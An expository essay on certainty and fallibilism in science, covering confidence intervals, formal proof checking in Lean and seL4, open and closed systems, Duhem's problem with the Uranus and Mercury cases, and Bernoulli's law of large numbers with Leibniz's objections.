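# Statistical Inference, Repeated Testing and Certain Knowledge in Science

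## What certainty and statistical confidence mean

Statistical inference is the practice of drawing conclusions about a quantity, a population or a process from a limited number of observations. Scientists use it to estimate the mass of a particle or to judge whether a drug works better than a placebo. They report the result with a margin of error, and later tests may strengthen or overturn it. By contrast, no observation can overturn a correct mathematical proof. Philosophers have argued since antiquity about whether scientific results based on observation can be that secure, and what to call them if they can't.

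### Deduction and induction

In a deductive argument, true premises guarantee a true conclusion. If all men are mortal and Socrates is a man, then Socrates must be mortal. In an inductive argument, the premises support the conclusion, perhaps very strongly, but the conclusion may still be false. Europeans who had seen thousands of swans, all of them white, had good reason to think that all swans are white, but they later found black swans in Australia.

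*Fallibility and Authority* (Roush, 2012) uses the swans to illustrate how new evidence can weaken an inductive argument without refuting its conclusion. If the Europeans had stayed at home and merely noticed that colour often varies within other species, they would have found no black swan, but their thousands of white ones would have given them less reason than before to believe that every swan is white. Still later evidence could strengthen the argument again. With a deductive argument, someone may discover that a premise was false, for example that some men are immortal, but no further fact can stop the conclusion from following from the premises.

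General claims in science go beyond the observations behind them, so they need induction somewhere. (Why induction deserves any trust at all is a further problem, which David Hume raised in the eighteenth century.)

### The old ideal of certain science

In *Posterior Analytics*, Aristotle says that we have scientific knowledge of a fact when we know its cause and know that the fact "could not be other than it is". We get such knowledge by demonstration, a deductive argument whose premises are true and necessary and explain the conclusion. Geometry is the natural model. A student who demonstrates that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles learns that this is true of every triangle and why it must be.

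The premises need support too, and Aristotle knew of thinkers who concluded that nobody has scientific knowledge, because every premise would need further premises without end. Others thought that proofs could be circular. Aristotle rejected both views and held that proofs start from first principles, which we know without demonstration. He also accepted that his standard rules out demonstrative knowledge of features that a thing merely happens to have.

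Philosophers call a fact contingent if it could have been different, such as the mass of a particular stone or the number of people who catch influenza this winter. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Certainty*, thinkers from antiquity to the end of the Middle Ages seem to have mostly agreed that true science concerned only necessary truths, and the idea of a science of the contingent emerged during the Scientific Revolution.

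In his *Meditations* (1641), Descartes kept the high standard but tried to meet it differently. He resolved to withhold assent from whatever was not "fully certain and indubitable", just as he would from a plain falsehood. His senses had sometimes deceived him, and he could find no sure sign that he was awake. If he might be dreaming, then physics, astronomy and medicine were doubtful, but arithmetic seemed to survive, since two plus three makes five even in a dream. So he imagined a powerful deceiver who led him astray even when he added two and three. The claim "I am, I exist" survived this doubt, because he had to exist in order to be deceived.

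Descartes did not propose to live by this rule. He wrote that his old opinions were still "highly probable" and more rational to believe than to deny. Elsewhere he called some beliefs morally certain, meaning that they were sure enough to guide conduct even though they could, strictly speaking, be false. The modern term is practical certainty, which means a probability so close to 1 that people treat the event as sure.

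"Certain" has several meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Certainty* calls a belief psychologically certain when the person who holds it is supremely convinced of it, and epistemically certain when it has the highest possible standing as a belief, roughly the best possible warrant. A person can be utterly convinced for silly reasons, or can have the best possible warrant without realising it and hesitate. This distinction is a problem for any test of certainty that relies on what a person is unable to doubt. If the person has no good reasons for being unable to doubt a belief, the inability is only a fact about their psychology, and if they do, those reasons make the belief certain and the inability adds nothing.

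High probability is also different from certainty. In a fair lottery with a million tickets and one winner, someone with a single ticket has a 99.9999% chance of losing but could still win. Adding more losing tickets raises that chance but never to 100%. Even a tiny gap matters because, as Roush points out, someone who gives a claim a probability of exactly 1 can never lower it under the rules of probability, whatever evidence arrives. Scientists who want to be able to discover that a claim is mistaken must therefore give it a probability below 1.

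### Fallibilism and its critics

Fallibilism is the view that a belief can be well supported, and perhaps count as knowledge, even though it might be false. Norton (2025) gives a version of the argument for it in *Inductive Fallibilism in small-e empiricism*. Inductive support, by definition, leaves open the possibility that the conclusion is false; otherwise it would be deduction. Since inductive support from experience is the only support we have for contingent claims, no contingent claim comes with an absolute assurance of truth.

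The argument depends mostly on the second step, which someone who trusts pure intuition about the world would reject. Norton (2026), in *small-e empiricism, Briefly*, defends the step by arguing from the historical record that Platonic insight, innate ideas and revelation have recovered results that observers had already found, but have produced no new ones that survived testing. That defence is itself inductive, and Norton claims only "some confidence" for it.

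Scepticism, the doctrine that we know almost nothing, is much stronger than fallibilism. Salow (2026) remarks in *Skepticism and Fallibilism* that it has few defenders today. For a fallibilist, Rescher (1998) writes in *Fallibilism*, scientific knowledge is "always provisional", but we can still have it. The two views differ over whether error is merely possible or probable. For example, a geologist can admit that the accepted age of a rock might be wrong without saying that it probably is.

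The chances of error do add up over many claims, though. Roush considers an author who believes every claim in a book and also writes in the preface that there is probably a mistake somewhere. These beliefs would be inconsistent if the author were 100% sure of each claim. But if the book makes 300 independent claims, each with a 99% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%, so the author should expect at least one mistake. Scientists are in the same position when they trust each of their established results and expect to revise some of them.

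Still, it sounds odd to say "I know it, but it might be false". Lewis (1996) uses that oddity in *Elusive knowledge* to argue for infallibilism, the view that knowledge excludes every possibility of error. If we grant that someone cannot rule out a way of being wrong, Lewis argues, we seem to grant that they don't know after all; fallible knowledge "just sounds contradictory". But we plainly do know a lot, even though far-fetched possibilities of error are everywhere, so Lewis lets the standard depend on context. A person knows something when their evidence eliminates every possibility in which it is false, except for the possibilities that we are properly ignoring. We properly ignore deceiving demons in daily life, but when we consider them in a philosophy seminar, we lose the knowledge until the seminar ends. Lewis adds that he would choose fallibilism over scepticism if he had to pick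 one.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two of the several explanations fallibilists have offered for why the sentence sounds odd. The first is that the sentence can be true but misleading, because mentioning a possibility of error suggests that it is relevant to whether the person knows, which clashes with the claim to know. The second is that people should assert only what is certain, so the first half of the sentence implies certainty and the speaker takes that back in the second half. *Epistemic Possibility, Concessive Knowledge Attributions, and Fallibilism* (2023) concedes more to Lewis. It treats the sentence as a real contradiction on one reading of "might", but maintains that our grounds for knowing something need not guarantee it. This keeps the central fallibilist idea but gives up the idea that we can know things that are not epistemically certain.

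Lewis's shifting standard also has critics. Jessica Brown defends fallibilism in a book whose central claim, according to Kelp, Carter and Simion (2022), is that people who reject scepticism and don't want knowledge to come and go with context should be fallibilists. Norton argues in *Empiricism, Epistemology and the Gettier Problem* (2026) that no set of rules can get around the fallibility of induction. For example, one of Lewis's rules forbids us to ignore whichever possibility is actually the case, but Lewis accepts that we may be unable to tell whether we have obeyed it. A physicist could not use that rule to find out which current theories are free of error. Much of this dispute is about when to apply the word "know". Both sides accept that the evidence for ordinary claims leaves open some possibility of error.

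Outside philosophy, people apply a cruder form of the infallibilist standard when they complain about a scientific theory that "they haven't proved it". Roush argues that this complaint undermines the authority of science by erasing the difference between good and bad evidence. If only proof counts, every empirical theory fails equally. Some listeners conclude that nobody knows anything, others that they may believe what they like, and either way the scientist's view carries no more weight than anyone else's. Even the best methods don't meet the standard, since Newton's mechanics had superb evidence behind it and was still, strictly speaking, false. Roush presents no surveys to show how many people reason like this. The logical point holds without them, but it applies only to the demand for proof and not to Lewis's milder infallibilism.

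Norton proposes replacing the usual philosophical concept of knowledge in science with strong inductive support from experience, either by redefining the word "knowledge" or by retiring it as a technical term. Philosophers usually define knowledge so that nobody can know a falsehood. Norton objects that we can check whether a contingent claim is true only by checking the evidence for it, so on that definition we can never point to a particular result and be assured that we know it. He illustrates this with a parable about a ruler who builds a Library of Truth and posts a guard to keep out any work whose truth is not assured. After a year the library is empty, while a library of well-justified works that scholars started in secret is filling rapidly. Physicists expect general relativity to fail at very small scales, but they have excellent evidence for it across a wide range of gravitational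 situations, so on Norton's proposal it can count as scientific knowledge within that range.

If knowledge didn't require truth, people could know things that are false, which most epistemologists find unacceptable. A defender of the usual definition can also reply that a condition may belong in a definition even if nobody can check it independently. An engineer may have only inspections as evidence that a bridge is sound, but "sound" still doesn't mean "passed its inspections". The dispute over the word seems to matter little for judging scientific results, because the support for a result is the part that anyone can examine.

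### Ten weighings of one object

For a simple measurement, statisticians can quantify part of that support. Suppose a technician weighs the same metal object ten times on one balance. The readings exceed 20 grams by 11, 16, 9, 13, 8, 15, 12, 9, 17 and 10 milligrams.

The mean is their sum divided by ten, which is 12 mg, so the best single estimate of the mass is 20.012 g. The standard deviation describes how widely the readings scatter. To calculate it, the technician squares each reading's distance from the mean, adds the squares to get 90, divides by nine (one less than the number of readings), and takes the square root, which is about 3.16 mg.

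The mean is steadier than a single reading, because readings that are too high partly cancel readings that are too low. Its own expected random error is the standard error, the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of independent readings:

$$\text{standard error} = \frac{3.16}{\sqrt{10}} \approx 1.0 \text{ mg}$$

A 95% confidence interval extends a certain number of standard errors to each side of the mean. For ten readings, that number is 2.26. It comes from Student's t distribution, which allows for the technician having estimated the scatter from so few readings. The interval therefore runs from about 9.7 to 14.3 mg above 20 g.

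The "95%" describes how often this procedure works in the long run. If the technician repeated the whole exercise a thousand times, with ten fresh weighings each time, and calculated a new interval from each set, about 950 of the intervals would contain the object's true mass. The technician has only one interval and can't tell from the calculation whether it contains the true mass.

People often misread the 95% figure. Only four of these ten readings lie inside the interval, so the figure is not the share of readings it contains. Averaged over many pairs of experiments, the second mean falls inside the first interval about 86% of the time, not 95%, because the second mean has its own random error. The object's mass is fixed, and this interval either contains it or doesn't, so the figure is also not the probability that the mass lies between these two numbers. To give the mass a probability,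 the technician would also need to say how probable its various possible values were before the weighing.

The 95% long-run success rate follows by deduction from the premises that the readings are independent of one another, their errors follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, and the balance has no systematic error, meaning an error that all the readings share. Whether this balance satisfies those premises is an inductive question, and we can't answer it from the ten readings. If the balance reads 5 mg too heavy every time, the scatter of the readings and the width of the intervals don't change, but nearly all of the thousand intervals miss the true mass.

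## Proof, experiment and closed systems

The theorem behind the technician's confidence intervals belongs to a closed system, while the balance belongs to an open one. A system is closed if its description covers everything that can affect the result, and open if factors left out of the description can change it. Whether a chess position is checkmate depends only on the rules and where the pieces are, so anyone who knows both can settle the question permanently. Who will win next month's tournament also depends on the players' health, their sleep and other factors that nobody could list in full.

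### What a formal proof makes certain

A formal proof starts from axioms and reaches its conclusion by steps that each follow a stated rule, so the conclusion is certain relative to those axioms and rules. The proof that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles, for example, needs Euclid's axiom about parallel lines. Nineteenth-century mathematicians replaced that axiom and developed consistent geometries in which the angles add up to more than two right angles or to less. Euclid's theorem still follows from his axioms, but whether physical space satisfies them became a question for measurement. According to general relativity, it does not quite satisfy them.

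People can also make mistakes when they check a proof. Hume wrote in *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), that the rules of the demonstrative sciences are "certain and infallible", but our fallible faculties often depart from them. A mathematician doesn't fully trust a new proof. Confidence grows with each rereading, grows more when friends approve, and is greatest when the learned world agrees. Hume concluded that this assurance is a kind of probability, which we build up from experience of how often such checks succeed. A clerk who makes one mistake in 10,000 additions has nearly a 10% chance of making at least one in the next 1,000. Hume observed that merchants rely on the structure of their accounts as well as on the accountant's skill.

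Hume then argued that the mathematician's estimate of their own reliability may also be wrong, as may their estimate of that estimate, and that an endless series of such doubts must reduce any belief to nothing. The arithmetic doesn't support this. If the first doubt multiplies the mathematician's confidence by 0.99, the second by 0.999, the third by 0.9999 and so on, the product never falls below 0.98. Hume himself thought that nobody could sincerely accept the sceptical conclusion. His earlier point about checking doesn't depend on this regress, though. De Pierris, in *Hume and Descartes on Skepticism with Regard to Demonstrative Reasoning*, treats the regress as a mere corollary of a more interesting argument about deduction that comes before it. When a tired reader checks a theorem, it is only probable that the reader has a correct proof, but that doesn't make the theorem itself merely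 probable.

### What machine checking changes

Computers can now check proofs. The mathematician writes the proof in the language of a proof assistant, such as Lean, and its core program, the kernel, tests every step against the rules of logic. Writing proofs this way used to take a huge amount of work. Formalising the proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack equal spheres, took about 20 years of human work (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). AI has reduced the work required. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, which its system had generated in 11 days.

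A kernel can contain programming mistakes. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about sequences of whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. Lean's creator explained that the file exploited a missing check in the kernel (de Moura (2026), *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*). A slightly outdated version of an independent checker also accepted the file, because of a second, unrelated bug. Lean's developers had a fix an hour after receiving the bug report.

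Lean's developers have since added a kernel that comes with its own proof of consistency. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) acknowledges that this proof removes one class of error and leaves others. The compiler that turns the kernel into a running program may have bugs, and the proof was itself checked by Lean's original kernel. The proof also assumes that the set theory behind it is consistent. Some assumption of this kind will always remain, because Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that no consistent formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove its own consistency.

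Even a perfect kernel can only check a proof against the formal statement it is given. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, has an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for natural numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$, and any $n$ of at least 3, $a^n + b^n$ never equals $c^n$. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, so the statement is false and no proof of it would pass. A mistranslation that happens to be true is more dangerous, because its proof will pass and only a reader who compares the formal statement with the original will notice the error.

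The same gap can exist between two versions of a proof. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that when an AI system translates a written proof into Lean, a successful check of the Lean version may give no confidence in the written one, because the system can change the argument. They found such a mismatch in OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up. The theorem still has its formal proof, but somebody has to check the written one separately.

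In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, accepts results that Lean has verified but calls doing so "basically an appeal to authority". As a methodological sceptic, he says, he doesn't know a result is true until he has studied it and convinced himself. By Hume's argument, he could still make a mistake while studying it. Machine checking concentrates that kind of doubt in a few places (the axioms, the kernel and the statement of the theorem) without removing it. Many people can examine these places, and other programs can test them.

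### A proof about a physical computer

The operating-system kernel seL4 is a good test of how much proof can establish about the physical world. An operating-system kernel (unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant) is the innermost program on a computer and controls which memory and devices other programs may use. seL4's developers completed a machine-checked proof of its correctness in 2009.

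The main theorem is that the C source code behaves exactly as a formal specification describes. This rules out whole classes of common bugs, such as buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. For some processors, a second proof extends the theorem to the binary code that the machine runs, so nobody has to trust the compiler. Further security theorems show that, in a correctly configured system, one program can't change another's data without permission, interfere with its access to resources or read its information.

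The premises in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* include the following:

- The hardware behaves as the formal model predicts, nobody has tampered with it, and it runs within its operating conditions.
- About 340 lines of low-level assembly code (on ARM processors) are correct, including the code that manages the hardware's caches.
- About 1,200 lines of boot code have loaded the kernel properly.
- No device that can write directly to memory overwrites the kernel.
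- Information can leak only through the channels that the hardware model contains. The developers know that this is false, since a program may be able to infer a secret from how long an operation takes, so the confidentiality theorem doesn't cover such leaks.
- The axioms of the logic are consistent, and the proof assistant checked this proof correctly.

The specification may also describe behaviour nobody wants. The seL4 developers write that formal proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean", so they still test verified code to check whether the specification matches what they intended.

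The seL4 developers report that in more than 15 years of use, nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the roughly 10,000 lines of verified code. Over the same period they found small defects in every class of unverified code, including the boot code, and in their assumptions about hardware. This is the developers' own count, and it would not include behaviour that follows a bad specification as a correctness defect. Independent researchers found something similar when they tested CompCert, a compiler with a correctness proof. After about six years of processor time, their tool had found no wrong-code errors in the version then under development, although it had found such errors in every other compiler they tested.

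Proof makes a large practical difference, but it can't guarantee how a physical machine will behave. The theorem about seL4 assumes that the hardware works correctly. If a cosmic ray flips a bit in memory, that assumption fails and the computer may not behave as proved, though the theorem remains true.

### Bhaskar's argument from experiment

Experimenters try to build physical setups that are close to closed systems. Charles-Augustin de Coulomb measured the force between electric charges using a rod that hung from a thin fibre and had a charged ball at one end. He brought a second charged ball near the first and measured how far the fibre twisted. The readings follow a regular pattern only if no draught disturbs the rod and no damp air drains the charge.

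In *A Realist Theory of Science* (1975), the British philosopher Roy Bhaskar based an argument about laws of nature on the effort such experiments require. He argued against the view, which goes back to Hume, that a causal law is a regular sequence of events in which B follows whenever A happens. Bhaskar's statements of the argument are scattered and compressed, but *Reconstructing Bhaskar's Transcendental Analysis of Experimental Activity* (McWherter, 2012) sets it out in order.

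If B always followed A in ordinary surroundings, scientists could simply watch and would have no reason to build apparatus. But they do build it, and we think the effort is worthwhile. On this argument, regular sequences must be fairly rare outside experiments.

Bhaskar concluded that the regular sequences experimenters produce in their laboratories are evidence for laws. If a law were nothing more than a regular sequence, experimenters would be making laws of nature instead of discovering them, and an assistant who bumped into Coulomb's apparatus would be breaking Coulomb's law. Bhaskar thought both consequences absurd.

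Scientists also apply laws outside the laboratory. In an interview with Buch-Hansen (2005), *Critical realism in the social sciences*, Bhaskar said that anyone who calls something a causal law assumes that it will operate outside the experimental setup. An autumn leaf doesn't fall with the uniform acceleration of Galileo's law because the air pushes it about, but gravity still pulls on it. If laws were regular sequences, either the leaf would refute Galileo's law or no law would govern the leaf. Bhaskar concluded that a law describes a tendency, a way in which something can act even when other causes hide the usual effect.

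Bhaskar's first step is weaker than it looks, because physicists also build apparatus to create conditions that rarely occur in nature, such as temperatures near absolute zero. They would need this apparatus even if nature were perfectly regular. But the example of the leaf is enough to show that many everyday sequences are irregular, which is all Bhaskar needs.

Defenders of the regularity view can answer the second step by saying that an experimenter adds an instance to a pattern that covers all times and places, but doesn't create the pattern. This works only if the pattern has no exceptions, so they have to build the apparent exceptions into the law. They can say, for example, that acceleration always depends on the total force, and that the leaf fits this pattern once we add the push of the air to the pull of gravity. Bhaskar's argument therefore defeats the simple formula "whenever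 A, then B" but not every theory that treats laws as patterns.

For the question of certainty, it matters less what laws are than what happens when someone takes a result out of the laboratory. They have to assume that nothing outside will counteract it. Repeating the experiment in the same shielded conditions doesn't test that assumption, even a million times over. (Some scientists argue for a related reason that nobody can verify a computer model of a natural system.)

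Nancy Cartwright, another philosopher of science, is more cautious than Bhaskar about how far laws reach. In *The Dappled World* (1999), she uses the term "nomological machine", from the Greek word for law, for an arrangement of parts with stable capacities that behaves regularly when it runs repeatedly in a stable enough environment. Coulomb's apparatus in a draught-free case is one. The solar system is a rare natural example, because nothing except the Sun and the other planets is close enough to affect a planet's motion noticeably.

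Cartwright holds that laws describe what such machines do, and that we have good evidence for them only where we can build a successful model. She uses Otto Neurath's example of a banknote swept by the wind across a square in Vienna. Bhaskar would say that the laws of mechanics operate on the banknote as on everything else. Cartwright grants that gravity still pulls on it but sees no good evidence that the laws of mechanics fix its path. Many physicists would reply that wind is only moving air, which obeys the same mechanics, and that the calculation is just too hard. Either way, nobody can predict where the banknote will land nearly as confidently as astronomers can predict an eclipse.

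### Degrees of closure

No laboratory is perfectly closed. Suppose the technician's 20-gram object is aluminium, but the technician calibrated the balance with steel weights. Aluminium takes up more space than the same mass of steel, so air buoys it up more and the object appears about 6 mg too light. If the technician calibrates and weighs in a chamber with a tenth of the air, the error falls to about 0.6 mg. Closure in this sense comes in degrees, and experimenters can often calculate how much an outside influence still affects the result. Where they can't shut a cause out, they may be able to randomise.

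Bhaskar's followers, who call themselves critical realists, use the terms differently. Fleetwood's *The Critical Realist Conception of Open and Closed Systems* defines a closed system as any part of the world in which events follow one another regularly, whether strictly or on average, and an open system as any part in which they don't. The definition is based on outcomes, not their causes. Critical realists use it to criticise economists, who in their view describe an open social world with equations that fit only closed systems.

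Several critics reply that closure must be a matter of degree. Jan Karlsson points out that nobody could run a workplace if working hours, tasks and pay changed at random every day, so a workplace must be partly closed. Tony Lawson, the economist who brought Bhaskar's ideas into economics, concedes that some economic relationships hold strictly enough for statistical methods to work, though only for a limited time and place. Simon Mohun and Roberto Veneziani argue that closure can therefore be more or less strict, and that economists can use equations more widely than Lawson allows.

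Fleetwood answers that Lawson is limiting where and when a regularity holds, not how regular it is. A pattern that holds only in Britain, and only for a year, is still a full regularity for that year. The workplace needs only what Lawson calls demi-regs, rough patterns of the form "when x happens, y sometimes follows, but not always". For example, people sometimes work longer hours when wages rise. A system with such patterns isn't chaotic but is still open. Another critic, Stephen Nash, objects that Lawson never says how regular a demi-reg has to be. Fleetwood replies that the social world itself is vague, and that a precise formula would misdescribe it.

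This reply keeps the definition consistent but leaves a practical problem. An economist who sees hours rise with wages in some years but not in others may be looking at a demi-reg or at a stable average relationship with a lot of scatter. In Fleetwood's example, the economist decides which it is by fitting an equation and checking that it passes the usual statistical tests, but a rough pattern could pass those tests in one sample and disappear in the next.

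The outcome-based definition can also encourage false confidence. A pendulum clock in an unheated hall may keep excellent time through a mild autumn. By Fleetwood's definition, it is part of a closed system for those months. But the clock was sensitive to temperature all along, and its owner couldn't have learned from the autumn's record that the first hard frost would affect it.

### Whether refutation can be certain

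If experiments can't establish a general law with certainty, perhaps they can at least refute one. Karl Popper based his philosophy of science on this idea in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934). No number of white swans entails that all swans are white, but one black swan contradicts it. If a theory T implies an observation O, then seeing O doesn't prove T, since a false theory can also make correct predictions. The failure of O, however, refutes T by deduction:

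$$T \Rightarrow O, \quad \neg O, \quad \text{therefore} \quad \neg T$$

Popper concluded that scientists should propose bold theories and try hard to refute them.

The French physicist Pierre Duhem had already identified the main difficulty in 1906. A theory in physics hardly ever implies an observation by itself. Scientists also need auxiliary hypotheses, for example about how a telescope works or which bodies are near enough to matter. If A stands for all of these together, the argument becomes:

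$$(T \land A) \Rightarrow O, \quad \neg O, \quad \text{therefore} \quad \neg (T \land A)$$

This is just as valid, but it shows only that T and A aren't both true. The scientist can't decide by logic alone which one to give up.

Duhem's example was the speed of light in water. Newton had thought of light as particles, and his theory implied that light travels faster in water than in air. In 1850 Léon Foucault found that it travels more slowly in water, and many physicists took this as proof that light is a wave. Duhem replied that Foucault had shown only that at least one of the assumptions behind Newton's prediction was false, and that somebody might devise a better theory of light particles. Albert Einstein had proposed in 1905, the year before Duhem's book appeared, that light comes in discrete quanta.

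The observation may be mistaken as well. Popper knew this and compared science to a building on piles driven into a swamp. Scientists accept an observation report by agreement and can reopen the question later. So the refutation follows with certainty from ¬O, which is itself uncertain.

Astronomers faced Duhem's problem twice in the nineteenth century, with opposite results. The first case was Uranus, which by the mid-1840s was about two minutes of arc from its predicted place, roughly a fifteenth of the Moon's apparent width. T was Newton's theory of gravity, and A included the assumption that no large unknown body was pulling on Uranus. George Airy, Britain's Astronomer Royal, considered whether T might be wrong, with gravity departing from Newton's law at great distances. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England gave up A instead and calculated where an unseen planet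 would have to be. On 23 September 1846 Johann Galle pointed the Berlin telescope where Le Verrier had suggested and found Neptune within one degree of that position.

Mercury's orbit is an ellipse, and its closest point to the Sun moves slowly around the Sun. The pull of the other planets accounts for most of this movement, but in 1859 Le Verrier reported that a small part was unexplained. The modern figure for that part is 43 seconds of arc per century, a rate at which a full circle would take about three million years. He again suggested unseen matter, either a planet or a group of small bodies inside Mercury's orbit. Edmond Lescarbault, a country doctor, then wrote that he had seen a dark spot cross the Sun that March. Le Verrier visited him, believed him and announced a new planet, soon named Vulcan.

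Astronomers looked for Vulcan for decades. Two observers reported it during the solar eclipse of 1878, but others saw nothing, and photographs of later eclipses showed no such planet. Even this didn't refute Newton's theory, because astronomers could change A again and suppose that a cloud of dust near the Sun was responsible. In 1894 Asaph Hall changed T slightly instead, suggesting that gravity weakens with distance to the power 2.00000016 rather than exactly 2. Physicists gave up Newton's theory as the exact truth about gravity only after November 1915, when Einstein showed that his general theory of relativity accounted for the missing 43 seconds without unseen matter.

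In such cases, Popper allowed scientists to save a theory with a new auxiliary hypothesis only if the hypothesis made the theory more testable. Neptune and Vulcan both satisfy this rule, since anyone with a good telescope could look for them. The rule is useful against excuses that nobody could check. But Le Verrier couldn't have used it in 1859 to predict that the method that had worked for Uranus would fail for Mercury, and astronomers had to search the sky to find that out.

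Einstein's calculation also relied on an auxiliary hypothesis, that the Sun is almost perfectly round. In 1967 Robert Dicke and Mark Goldenberg reported that the Sun was flattened enough to account for about 3 of the 43 arcseconds, which would have made general relativity's prediction wrong. Later measurements found a much rounder Sun.

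## Repeated trials and practical certainty

A scientist who can't make a result certain can often make it very probable by repeating the same trial. In ten tosses of a fair coin, the share of heads may easily be 30% or 70%. In ten thousand tosses, it will almost certainly lie between 48% and 52%. People believed something like this long before anyone proved it. Jacob Bernoulli, a mathematician in Basel, wrote that even the stupidest person knows by instinct that more observations mean less danger of error. He wanted to know how much the danger shrinks as observations are added, and whether it ever stops shrinking.

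### Bernoulli's theorem

Bernoulli came to the question through a marriage contract, according to *The difficult birth of stochastics* (Mattmüller, 2014). In the winter of 1685–86 he was working out how a couple should divide their expected inheritances if one of them died, so he needed to know the chance that a bride would outlive her father. A gambler can calculate the chances in a dice game by counting the equally possible throws, but nobody can count the diseases that might kill a bride or her father. Bernoulli decided that he had to estimate such chances from what happened in many similar cases. By about 1689 he had a proof that this method works, which he said he valued more than squaring the circle. He died in 1705, and the proof appeared in 1713 in his unfinished book *Ars Conjectandi* (The Art of Conjecturing).

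In the last part of the book, translated into English as *On the Law of Large Numbers* (Bernoulli, 2005), Bernoulli asks whether enough observations can raise the probability of having found the true ratio above any level short of certainty. The probability might instead level off at, for example, three quarters, and then more observations would not help.

Bernoulli imagined an urn that holds 3,000 white pebbles and 2,000 black ones. Someone who doesn't know these numbers draws a pebble, notes its colour, puts it back and draws again. Let $p$ be the true share of white pebbles, here 3/5, and let $X$ be the number of white pebbles in $n$ draws. Bernoulli proved that for any margin $\varepsilon$, however narrow, and any odds $c$, however long, some number of draws is enough to make

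$$P\left(\left|\frac{X}{n} - p\right| > \varepsilon\right) < \frac{1}{c+1}$$

and that every larger number is enough too. In words, with enough draws the odds are better than $c$ to 1 that the observed share lies within the chosen margin of the true one. There is no ceiling.

The margin is essential because the chance that *exactly* three fifths of the draws are white falls as the number of draws increases, from about 25% in ten draws to under 3% in a thousand.

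To prove the theorem, Bernoulli wrote out the probability of every possible number of white pebbles. The probabilities are highest when three fifths of the draws are white and fall more and more steeply on both sides. He then showed how to choose $n$ so that the probabilities inside the margin add up to more than $c$ times those outside it.

Bernoulli calculated how many draws would give odds of 1,000 to 1 that the observed share of white pebbles would lie between 58% and 62%, a margin of 1/50 on either side of the true share. His formula gives 24,728 draws for the upper limit and 25,550 for the lower one, so he used the larger number. For odds of 10,000 to 1 he needed 31,258 draws, and for 100,000 to 1 he needed 36,966. Each further factor of ten in the odds requires another 5,708 draws, and no finite number of draws would give certainty.

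These numbers are much larger than they need to be. In 1733 Abraham De Moivre found that the observed share scatters around the true one in nearly a normal distribution, whose standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Odds of 1,000 to 1 correspond to about 3.29 standard errors on each side. Setting this equal to the margin of 0.02 gives

$$n \approx 0.6 \times 0.4 \times \left(\frac{3.29}{0.02}\right)^2 \approx 6{,}500$$

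which is about a quarter of Bernoulli's figure. An exact computer calculation in *A Tricentenary history of the Law of Large Numbers* (Seneta, 2013) gives 6,491. Someone who doesn't know the true share can assume the worst case, an urn that is half white, and needs only slightly more draws, about 6,770.

The theorem describes what draws from a known urn will probably show, but Bernoulli wanted to infer the contents of an unknown urn from the draws. The theorem partly allows this, because whenever the observed share is within 0.02 of the true share, the true share is within 0.02 of the observed one. Someone who always estimates the true share this way will therefore be right more than 1,000 times in 1,001. Like the technician's 95%, that is a success rate for the procedure. Finding the probability that this particular urn is 60% white also requires Bayes's theorem and a probability for each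 possible urn, assigned before the draws.

### Independence and constant chances

The two main premises of Bernoulli's theorem are that the trials are independent, so that one result doesn't change the chances of another, and that the probability is the same in every trial. The person at the urn satisfies both by returning each pebble and mixing well.

Later mathematicians relaxed these premises. Siméon-Denis Poisson, who introduced the name "law of large numbers" in 1837, let the probability differ from trial to trial. The observed share then stays close to the average of those probabilities, although Seneta points out that this average may keep drifting. Pavel Nekrasov argued that the law required some form of independence. Andrei Markov refuted this in 1906 by constructing a sequence of dependent trials that obeys the law, the first of what are now called Markov chains.

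The law of large numbers fails under some kinds of dependence. In 1839 Irénée-Jules Bienaymé considered causes that persist through a whole set of trials. Suppose someone tosses a coin to choose between an urn that is 40% white and one that is 80% white, and then makes every draw from the chosen urn. Before the toss, each draw has a 60% chance of being white. But because all the draws come from the same urn, the observed share of white will settle near 40% or 80%, not 60%, however many draws are made.

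### Leibniz's objection

In October 1703, Bernoulli described his theorem to Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, the German philosopher and mathematician. Bernoulli wrote that if the young man outlived the old man in 1,000 observed pairs and died first in 500 others, he could safely conclude that the first outcome was twice as probable as the second. Leibniz doubted that deaths could be treated like pebbles drawn from an urn.

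Leibniz answered late that year in a letter included in Leibniz and Bernoulli's *Correspondence Regarding the Art of Conjecturing*. He argued that a finite number of trials can't determine something that depends on infinitely many circumstances. Patterns in nature, he said, hold only in general. New diseases keep appearing, so a record of past deaths, however long, doesn't limit how people will die in the future. He compared the problem to finding a comet's path, since infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of observed positions.

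Beeley (2025), in *Promoting and Perfecting the ars conjectandi*, connects this with Leibniz's work as a lawyer and diplomat, which taught him that two cases rarely share all their circumstances. Leibniz granted that estimates from experience would be good enough in practice and denied only that they could be perfect.

Bernoulli replied to each point in 1704:

- **Infinitely many causes.** Two infinite quantities can still have a definite ratio, and we can know a ratio well enough without knowing it exactly. Archimedes, for example, had shown that the ratio of a circle's circumference to its diameter lies between 223/71 and 22/7.
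- **New diseases.** If diseases multiply, people must make new observations. Anyone who used current records from London or Paris to work out how long our remote ancestors lived would be badly wrong.
- **The comet.** If five observed positions lie on a parabola, the case for a parabola is stronger than with four, because the fifth rules out infinitely many other curves. Bernoulli admitted that the inference would still be flimsy without the assumption that the path is a simple curve. He thought this assumption reasonable because nature seems to follow the simplest paths.

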